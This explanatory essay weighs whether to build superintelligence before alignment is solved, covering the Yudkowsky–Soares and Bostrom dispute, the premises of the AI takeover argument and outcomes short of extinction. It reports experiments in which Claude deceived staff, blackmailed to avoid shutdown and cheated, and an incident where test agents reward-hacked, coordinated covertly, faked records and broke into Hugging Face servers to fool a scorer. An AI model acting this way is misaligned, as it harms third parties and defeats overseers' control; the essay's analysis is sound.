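# Misaligned AGI, Survival and Life Extension: Whether to Build Superintelligence Before Alignment Is Solved

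## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. People who expect such a system disagree about whether to hurry or to wait. Some fear that it, or a stronger system developed from it, would kill everyone, and they want nobody to build it until researchers know how to prevent that. Others answer that everyone now alive will die anyway, of ageing or disease, and that advanced AI is the best hope of changing this, so each year of waiting also leads to deaths.

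Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

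The two sentences use the same words for different events. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that everybody dies at about the same time and nobody comes after. Bostrom means that the people now living will die one by one, as people always have, while others are born. He puts the present rate at 170,000 deaths a day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Yudkowsky and Soares think the surgery would almost certainly be fatal and that there are other treatments to try.

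### The terms

A program that could do an accountant's work one day and a translator's the next, without being rebuilt, would be well on the way to AGI, while one that only predicts the shapes of proteins would not, however well it did so. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, such as one that could design better drugs than any pharmaceutical company and better computer chips than any chip maker. Bostrom doesn't draw a precise line between AGI and superintelligence because his argument doesn't depend on one. Many writers move from one term to the other because they expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly. Yudkowsky explains the reasoning through the statistician I. J. Good's term "intelligence explosion": a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself, become smarter, and so get better at rewriting itself.

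An AI system is aligned if what it pursues fits what people intend or would accept, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Suppose a hospital asks a system to shorten its waiting list. The system is aligned, at least in this task, if it finds ways to treat patients sooner, but misaligned if it shortens the list by removing patients it hasn't treated.

AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. For example, AI systems would have taken over if they ran the armies and power grids and people could no longer switch them off, even if the systems kept everyone fed.

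Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A common example is an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, and a permanent takeover that leaves people alive could also count. Ageing does not count because, although it kills nearly everyone who escapes other causes of death, new generations replace those who die. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and his critics is about how much this difference matters.

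Radical life extension is medicine that stops or reverses ageing, so that people live for centuries. A cancer drug that gives patients another five years does not count. In Bostrom's example, everyone keeps the mortality hazard (the chance of dying per year) of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. If the hazard stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, which here is 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

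### Three claims in one word

It is tempting to sum the matter up by saying that aligned AGI is a precondition for survival and for a much longer life. That sentence runs together three claims that need quite different evidence:

- (a) If anyone builds AGI, humanity survives only if that AGI is aligned.
- (b) People now alive will get radical life extension only if someone builds advanced AI.
- (c) Aligned AGI would be enough to give it to them.

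A person can hold any one of these and reject the other two. A biologist would hold only (a) if she thought that a misaligned AGI would be lethal, that human researchers will cure ageing without AI within thirty years, and that no AI could speed up the clinical trials. Someone else might hold only (b), believing that ageing is too complex to cure without AI, but doubting that AI would be enough and expecting people to survive alongside a misaligned system. A third person could hold only (c), believing that aligned AGI would cure ageing, that ordinary medicine would also cure it somewhat later, and that a misaligned AGI would be a nuisance but not lethal.

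The table shows which conclusion about timing each combination supports. The only reason to hurry it includes is the hope of a longer life, and it leaves out AI's other possible effects.

| (a) Survival requires alignment | (b) Life extension requires AI | (c) Aligned AGI is enough | What follows for timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A real dilemma: launching early risks everyone, and waiting loses those who die meanwhile. The odds of alignment, and how fast they improve, decide it. |
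| Yes | Yes | No | The same dilemma with a smaller prize, so less risk is worth taking and a longer wait makes sense. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wait for alignment and pursue longer lives by other means; an early AGI could at most bring the treatments sooner. |
| Yes | No | No | Wait for alignment; haste buys little or nothing. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The best case for speed: delay costs lives, and a failure of alignment need not. |
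| No | Yes | No | Some case for speed, since AI is one of several things that have to arrive. |
| No | No | Yes | A modest case for speed, worth the years by which AGI would beat ordinary medicine. |
| No | No | No | Life extension gives little reason to hurry; other considerations settle the date. |

None of the three claims contains a probability. Claim (a) makes survival depend on alignment but does not specify how likely alignment is. Two people could therefore accept all three claims and still disagree completely about timing, if one thinks the first AGI has a 95 per cent chance of being aligned and the other thinks it has a 5 per cent chance. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book goes well beyond (a), because it adds the claim that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like present knowledge will fail to align it.

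The two camps hardly differ on (c). The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, a furious reply to Bostrom, grants that an aligned superintelligence would offer excellent prospects for radical life extension. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, accept that smarter-than-human AI could defeat the diseases of ageing far faster than people could, but they reject (b). They argue that biomedical research can go on without superintelligence, that narrow AI tools can help it, and that brain preservation might keep the dying preserved until medicine can revive them. They write that people would die because of a delay, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". This puts them in the third row of the table, and they also think the chance of alignment is very low.

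Bostrom is harder to place because he does not hold (a) and does not strictly hold (b). He thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everybody, and he notes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. He also allows that anti-ageing therapies might come from ordinary medicine or from weaker AI. Taken literally, these views support only the modest case for speed in the seventh row, yet he argues that high risks are often worth accepting. He reaches that conclusion because he treats (b) as roughly true for the people in his calculation. His basic model assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average, and he finds a breakthrough by other means more plausible if AGI is still several decades off.

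So (b) comes in degrees. If people living today have a fair chance of very long lives without AGI, they have far more to lose from a failed launch, and Bostrom accepts that the best launch date could then be considerably later. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group commentary on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, had already argued that even those who care only about existing people should fear extinction again once society has a modest chance of greatly extending life through specific technologies.

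### How the dispute arose

The disagreement began within transhumanism, a movement of people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Transhumanists wanted both smarter minds and longer lives, and in the 1990s they saw little tension between the two. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) had told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. That event became known as "the Singularity". Transhumanists on the Extropians email list argued over it at length. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes both Vinge and the young Yudkowsky among the debaters.

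Yudkowsky was then fully in favor of speed. When he announced his web pages in November 1996, he gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). He also wanted the long lives, and in *Singularity Fun Theory* he set out to show that someone with infinite time could have an infinite amount of fun.

Yudkowsky (2008) later described the outlook behind this in *Raised in Technophilia*. He had grown up thinking that people who worry aloud about technology mostly do harm, and he still saw evidence for that view. He cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by holding back medicines that work, which is a small-scale version of the argument that delay kills. In 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things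 atom by atom), he first noticed that a technology might end all intelligent life from Earth. Until then he had thought that only individual lives were at stake.

The discovery made Yudkowsky hurry more. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed finishing a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnological war could destroy humanity. He also advised his allies to be ready to fight or evade AI regulation. Like Bostrom in 2026, he argued that waiting is dangerous too and that AI is the way to escape the danger, though Bostrom is mostly concerned with ordinary death rather than nanotechnology.

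In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 describes the original aim as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. This may oversimplify slightly. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the official purpose from 2000 on as creating a self-improving AI that was "Friendly", the early word for aligned, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated the design of a benevolent system as a problem in its own right. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalls that he had accepted friendliness as something to work on but did not believe he could really fail at it, which reconciles the two accounts.

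He gave up that belief in late 2002, when he worked out what his 1997 proposals would have done if anyone had carried them out. He concluded that clever arguments for tolerating a risk don't reduce it, and that the only safe rule for somebody as ignorant as he had been was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." The institute turned to alignment around 2003.

Some others who wanted AGI disagreed with him about claim (a). In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) set out the institute's argument that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably not keep humans around. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises but rejected them.

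For most of the next two decades the institute tried to solve alignment, and by its own account it did not get far enough. In 2023 it made an international halt its main objective because it had lost hope that a technical solution would arrive in time and had become more hopeful about public opinion. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone solves alignment. Yudkowsky's goal has changed less than his timetable, though. The same strategy update says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

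Bostrom seems to have moved in the opposite direction. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" took the impersonal view, on which possible future people count as well as existing ones, and showed that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. In 2013 he valued cutting that risk by a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. *Superintelligence*, a best-seller according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), brought the danger from AI to a wide public. It ended by calling the reduction of existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective".

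After that, the 2026 paper shocked many readers, including Häggström, although he had noticed hints in an October 2025 interview and, looking back, in the 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. Bostrom still thinks AI might cause extinction, as Häggström acknowledges, but he has changed whose interests he counts. The new paper takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

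The conclusion he draws from that view is not new either. *Superintelligence 27* shows that the 2014 book already said the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because present people may die before advanced technology can save them. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's defends the narrow focus as a way of studying one part of a more complicated ethics at a time. Häggström does not accept this as an excuse. He argues that an author is responsible for what he publishes first and what he postpones, and that a misaligned superintelligence may arrive before the postponed half is published.

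## Why a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone

Häggström's complaint has force only if a misaligned superintelligence would probably be lethal. The best-known argument that it would be comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the upshot: people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The central steps are older than the book, and set out as premises the argument runs roughly like this:

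1. People can build superintelligence.
2. Greater capability does not bring human-friendly goals with it.
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Present training methods do not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend.
5. A superintelligent system could defeat human resistance.
6. The first serious failure may leave nobody a second try.

The argument requires only a machine that has other goals and treats people as an obstacle to them, not one that hates people. The premises lead to a permanent loss of human control, but whether everyone would then die is a separate question.

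### Capability and goals

Both camps accept premise 1. Chess programs already beat every human player, and the premise extends this to nearly every field. Progress may stop short of that, and Adler grants in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence won't kill anyone if nobody manages to build it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the usual reason for expecting progress to continue. For a decade, AI systems have improved at nearly every skill researchers can measure as developers added computing power and training tasks, and AI now writes much of the code for the next systems. Amodei admits that the trend might not continue. But anyone who wants to hurry for the sake of longer lives is also counting on it, because the cures they hope for depend on superintelligence being built.

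Premise 2 is known as the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A final goal is whatever an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures the two as axes at right angles, so that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or calculating the decimals of pi. This is possible because the same skill can serve opposite goals. A chess engine plays well by foreseeing where each move leads. If a programmer changes its goal from winning to losing, it will use the same foresight to find the quickest way to lose, and becoming better at chess won't change that goal.

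Someone who believes in objective moral truths may doubt this. A mind clever enough to discover everything else would presumably discover those truths too, and understanding them might move it to act well. MIRI began in 2000 on roughly that assumption. Bostrom cites David Hume, who held that a belief can't motivate anyone without a desire, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a stronger desire could override them, or a system might plan superbly without being able to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, which is the ability that would make a superintelligence dangerous.

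In a blog post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the orthogonality thesis one of the crucial underpinnings of its case. The thesis is a good answer to the hope that a machine will be kind because it is clever. But it is only a claim about which minds are possible, and Bostrom himself warns that it doesn't show how easy a given goal would be to build in. In 2012 he thought simple goals like calculating pi would probably be easier to build in than human ones. Developers have since trained AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and a system that starts from human writing may well start nearer to human values than a mind picked at random from his graph. So premise 2 removes one reason for confidence but adds little reason for fear, and the reasons for fear have to come from premises 3 and 4.

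### Why different goals call for the same means

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their makers explicitly counteract them. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates these tendencies with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop him permanently. It would also resist attempts to make it care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. More computing power would improve its play and money would pay for tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid any of these things.

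Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, and acquiring better technology and more resources. He found the word "drive" misleading, since people fill out their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

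Giving an AI a modest goal protects people less than one might expect. Bostrom imagines an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep recounting them, because each check makes it very slightly more probable that the job is done. If it has nothing better to do, it will go on checking, and it can always use more resources to do so. He also describes an AI that calculates pi and behaves well only while that gets it more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. However, Bostrom says the reasons for unlimited expansion apply most clearly to a superintelligence without serious rivals, and he concedes that competition between such systems complicates matters in ways nobody fully understands.

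Amodei objects to this whole style of reasoning. He says the pessimists expect a system trained on many different tasks to notice that power helps with all of them, and then to seek power everywhere. He thinks they have mistaken a loose argument about incentives for a proof, and that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out wrong. He also thinks they wrongly assume that an AI model pursues one narrow goal and works out every means from it. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so that the model doesn't have to derive the method from the goal.

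A programming agent may know that controlling more computers would help it finish its program and still just write the program, because training has shaped it to think about code when someone asks for code. Similarly, many people know that power would serve their aims but never seek it.

Häggström accepts that many predictions of disaster rest on instrumental convergence, but he thinks Amodei is uncharitable to describe them as predictions that disaster is inevitable. He dismisses the rest of Amodei's complaint as a mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. If laboratory work has taught Amodei that the predictions will fail in ways that are good for humanity, Häggström says, he owes everyone the concrete reasoning. This is a little unfair, because Amodei's point about humanlike characters is concrete reasoning, and Häggström does not discuss it. But Häggström is right that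 the reasoning would have to show why the predictions will fail in a good way, since being unable to predict an AI's behavior is no reason to expect it to behave well. Amodei more or less agrees. He worries that a model might learn rebellion from science fiction, carry a moral principle to a murderous extreme, or decide that it is in a video game whose other players it must eliminate. He rejects the claim that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable, but still calls it a real risk.

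The chess robot is best read as a warning about systems that work out their own means to an end. How far future AI will do this is an open question, but competition may push developers towards it. Somebody will be tempted to build a system that pursues its goals relentlessly if it gets more done than one with good habits.

### Whether training instils the intended goals

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour they like and adjusting the system to do more of it. They do not write its goals directly, and they hope it has learned what they meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a well-known case of this going wrong, in which a program rewarded for hitting targets in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking.

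Yudkowsky has long thought that careless scoring is only part of the problem. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it does not correct a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case. A system that wants to help people and one that wants high marks will act alike until the two goals require different actions.

Experiments have produced behaviour of this kind on purpose. Amodei describes three with Claude, Anthropic's own model:

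- Researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic's employees and undermined their instructions.
- Researchers told Claude that a shutdown was coming, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from the other leading developers often did the same.
- Researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and afterwards it behaved destructively in other ways too, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The remedy was to tell it to cheat whenever it could, because that would help the researchers understand the environments, and with those instructions the wider bad behaviour did not follow.

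The blackmail experiment also bears on premise 3, since the model acted to avoid a shutdown. Critics call such experiments entrapment because researchers build a situation that leads naturally to bad behaviour, then treat that behaviour as surprising. The blackmail scenario does look open to that charge. Amodei answers that real training may contain traps like these that nobody notices until later, and that the cheating experiment used environments from Anthropic's production training.

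The strongest objection to premise 4 is that today's models mostly do what people want, and that their developers check this before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, cites an earlier assessment that rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model, as "very low", and adds that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The thezvi blog post *Claude Opus 5* quotes Anthropic's rating of Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

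There are two reasons not to carry these ratings over to superintelligence. First, models can tell when they are being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its evaluations, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internals so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. Second, a developer's rating can rest partly on the model's limitations. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues partly that the model was not capable of undermining the tests, in part because it was not reliable enough on complex tasks. That is a sensible argument about a weak model, but a superintelligence would by definition not have this limitation.

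### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an AI misbehaved on a large scale outside any staged scenario. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet.

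Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one.

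The agents' motive was narrow. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve as set. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags by cheating. They then worried that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them, and most of what followed, including the attack, was an attempt to find out how the scorer worked and to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company's servers did not raise the agents' scores.

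This is strong evidence for premise 4. OpenAI meant to train models that solve hard problems. In one training run behind the main model involved, it later found increasing rates of complex cheating and of probing for hidden files and weak spots, which the training had reinforced. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face lay outside their task and attacked it anyway, so knowing what the designers intended was not enough to make them act on it. Developers want agents to be persistent, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment.

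The evidence on premise 3 is more mixed. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group later, much as instrumental convergence predicts. However, Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same investigation, describes "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn something about the scorer. That would be odd behaviour for the chess robot, but it fits Bostrom's earlier argument that software existing in many copies has little reason to preserve any one of them, so long as something carries its goal forward.

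OpenAI had said early on that the models acted without malice. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was rather cautiously mapping out what it could do. At least 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of those the investigators had, contained faked records of what an agent had done. But all the fakes they saw were small tests, and Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is reassuring about whatever character the agents may have, but the argument that a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone does not depend on malice.

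Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their investigation. They had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable, and they looked almost only at the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. OpenAI has partly answered the second question, but nobody has answered the first, which matters more for premise 3.

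According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during tests before release.

### Whether people could resist, and try again

To explain premise 5, Yudkowsky and Soares say a superintelligence would crush human resistance as easily as a modern chess program crushes the best human player. A beginner playing such a program can be sure of losing even though he can't predict which move will beat him. To predict it, he would have to be as good as the program.

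But chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, while in the real world even a brilliant plan needs materials, experiments and time. Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, thinks AI researchers have been too casual about the question of how a computer program could kill people. His own answer is an engineered disease. Many biologists doubt that even a superintelligence could design one to kill everyone, because the biological data it would need do not exist. Smith urges readers not to listen to them, arguing that experts mistake what is hard for humans for what is hard in itself. He gives the example of human language, which researchers struggled with until AI models learned it.

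His reply shows that the biologists could be wrong, but his comparison is weaker than he suggests. Language models had most of the internet to learn from. The biologists say no comparable data exists for this problem, and it isn't obvious that greater intelligence can replace experiments nobody has done.

Others expect AI systems to keep one another in check, as rival people and states do. Amodei doubts this because developers use similar training methods and many systems may derive from a few base models, so they could all fail in the same way at the same time. Where attack is easier than defence, a few bad systems might also do great damage despite many good ones. These arguments show only that the checks might fail.

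The evidence from 2026 has little bearing on premise 5. The agents in July overcame some serious defences, but they also got in each other's way, and people shut them down. METR reached a similar conclusion when it assessed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, according to a summary on the data site URIBurner, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. METR judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small operations outside their developers' control, but could not make them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. No test of present models can settle how a far more capable system would fare against such an effort.

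Premise 6 explains why Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to find out by trying. As Adler points out, they don't consider alignment impossible, and with enough attempts people might well work it out. Aircraft became safe because engineers studied the crashes, but if a superintelligence took over, nobody would be able to study what went wrong. Practice on weaker systems helps only if the lessons carry over to stronger ones. The pi-calculating AI shows why they might not, since a system too weak to win a conflict has reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Amodei, who is much more hopeful, also thinks hidden flaws are especially likely to surface when systems become more powerful than people, because they can then do so many more things.

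The opposing view is that people can correct AI gradually, because it improves in steps and each generation makes mistakes that people can survive and learn from. Lawfare also finds it unsettled what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. The Hugging Face incident is a good example of a survivable mistake. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", delayed training runs, tightened the isolation of its agents and spent more on monitoring their reasoning.

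In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what that meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new board. The company did correct the problem, but only after it had first removed a symptom and continued testing. The case for or against delay depends partly on whether alignment research is improving fast enough for the response to be better next time.

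### Multiplying the premises

The conclusion needs all six premises, so it can't be more probable than the weakest of them. If they were independent, one could simply multiply. The figures below are for illustration, and assume equal confidence in every premise:

| Probability of each premise | Probability that all six hold |
|---|---|
| 99% | 94% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 50% | 2% |

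By this calculation, someone who thinks each premise is quite likely, at 80 per cent, should think the conclusion rather unlikely. A single doubtful premise also makes the conclusion unlikely. Someone who gives premise 5 only 20 per cent, because he thinks people would win, and gives the other five 95 per cent each should give the conclusion about 15 per cent.

But the premises are not independent. The correct rule takes each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true:

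P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Suppose somebody grants premises 1 and 2 and gives each of the other four a probability of 70 per cent. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. But suppose her doubts all come from not knowing whether advanced AI will be a relentless planner or a bundle of trained habits, which she thinks equally likely. She gives each of the four premises 95 per cent if it is a planner and 45 per cent if it is a bundle of habits. The chance that all four hold is then the average of 0.95⁴ and 0.45⁴, or about 43 per cent, nearly double the first estimate, even though each premise still has an overall probability of 70 per cent.

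Correlation can also lower the result. Suppose premises 4 and 6 each have a probability of 60 per cent. If they are independent, the probability that both are true is 36 per cent. But if training often goes wrong, it will probably go wrong early and in public, as it did in July 2026, giving people some practice before the stakes are highest. Premise 6 might then have a probability of only 40 per cent if premise 4 is true, and 90 per cent if premise 4 is false and the first failure comes as a complete surprise. Premise 6 still averages 60 per cent, but the probability that both are true falls to 24 per cent.

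The final probability also depends on how many steps someone divides the argument into. Six steps at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent. A critic who splits each step in two and leaves every piece at 90 per cent gets 28 per cent without having learned anything about AI. Even a correct product covers only this one route to disaster. In the scenario Smith wrote to answer the sceptics, an angry teenager gets a superintelligence to help him start the plague. The AI does exactly what its user asks, so the scenario doesn't depend on premises 3 and 4.

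## Outcomes between full alignment and extinction

The AI in Smith's scenario does exactly what a teenager asks, and people die anyway. An AI might also pursue goals that nobody intended and leave people alive. Neither case fits the two-way choice between "aligned, so we live" and "misaligned, so we die". That choice also treats survival and a much longer life as a single prize. At least five outcomes need separate treatment:

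| Outcome | Do people survive? | Do they get much longer lives? |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI, benefits shared | Yes | Very probably, if the biology allows it |
| AI obedient to a small group | The group does; others do if it lets them | The group does; others do if it shares the treatments |
| Misaligned AI, humans survive | Yes, though many may die in the takeover | Only if the AI has some reason to provide them |
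| Misaligned AI, fatal | No | No |
| No AGI | The species does; individuals die as they do now | Only if ordinary medicine or weaker AI manages it |

"Fatal" is slightly ambiguous. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicidal" for events in which all or almost all humans die. Whether a few people survive makes little difference to any one person's chances, but it matters a great deal from the impersonal view because the survivors could have descendants.

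### AI that obeys a few people

Aligning an AI with what people intend doesn't settle whose intentions it follows. A system that carries out every order of one president is aligned with the president and may be a catastrophe for everybody else. Better alignment techniques don't remove this danger and could increase it, because they would make AI more useful to a dictator, who needs to be able to control it.

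Past rulers needed soldiers, farmers and tax collectors, who could refuse to work. A ruler with a superintelligence would need none of them, so he would have no economic reason to enslave people or to keep them alive. He could share life extension very cheaply, and a merely selfish ruler might do so for the gratitude. He could also ration it to discourage opposition, since people who needed a treatment every year to stay young would risk losing it if they opposed him. He would also take it himself. Stalin ruled until a stroke killed him, but a dictator who didn't age might stay in power indefinitely.

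One proposed safeguard is for several countries to build AGI together. A guest on Robert Wiblin's podcast argues that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian, but a whole coalition is unlikely to. Several countries writing an AI's constitution together would also be less likely to make the AI loyal to one head of state. This seems right, though a coalition could still withhold the benefits from everyone outside it.

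### How many people a takeover would kill

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives several reasons why a misaligned AI that had taken over and was indifferent to people would kill them. It could burn living things for energy. If it built collectors around the Sun that caught all the light, Earth would freeze. People might also build a second superintelligence if left alone, and that could be a serious rival. Soares expects that killing people would be easier than guarding against this.

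Ryan Greenblatt accepts that everyone would die if the AI had no motive at all to spare them, but in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* he argues that a tiny motive might be enough because sparing people would require so little. He thinks it would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take a trillionth. A trillionth of the world economy's yearly output of roughly $100 trillion is $100, and people spend far more than that each year on protecting animals they have no use for.

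Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so would take few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he calculates that leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give away $77 for purposes that don't interest him. This is a good answer to people who think the solar system is too big for an AI to bother with Earth, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's view that the AI might care slightly about people. In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that a very small amount of caring would be enough to spare humanity.

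The two sides mostly disagree about how hard it is to get an AI to care slightly about humans. Yudkowsky thinks it is about as hard as getting it to care completely. He compares it to writing a computer system that runs as Windows 11 for only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require writing all of Windows 11. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI that held all human values but gave them little weight might set aside a small, pleasant corner of the universe for people. An AI that held only a few humanlike values might instead want to preserve humanity but also edit it, much as conservationists might edit mosquitoes that kill children. It might also grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or enforce the morality of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

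They offer these cases as illustrations and expect that things would never actually get even this far. But people survive in most of them, at least for a while, so the cases are much better evidence that slight concern wouldn't give people a good life than that it wouldn't keep them alive. An AI that cared at all about what people want could also ask them, and most would tell it not to kill them.

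In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that near-misses are so disastrous. Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence with every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same perfect day forever. Grace answers that leaving out a whole value is a mistake people make when writing their values down from memory, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. AI systems that learn faces from examples hardly ever leave out noses. If they learn values equally well, they might differ from us only about as much as we differ from one another. She admits that this wouldn't hold for a system that only pretended to have the intended goals, because its real goals could be almost anything.

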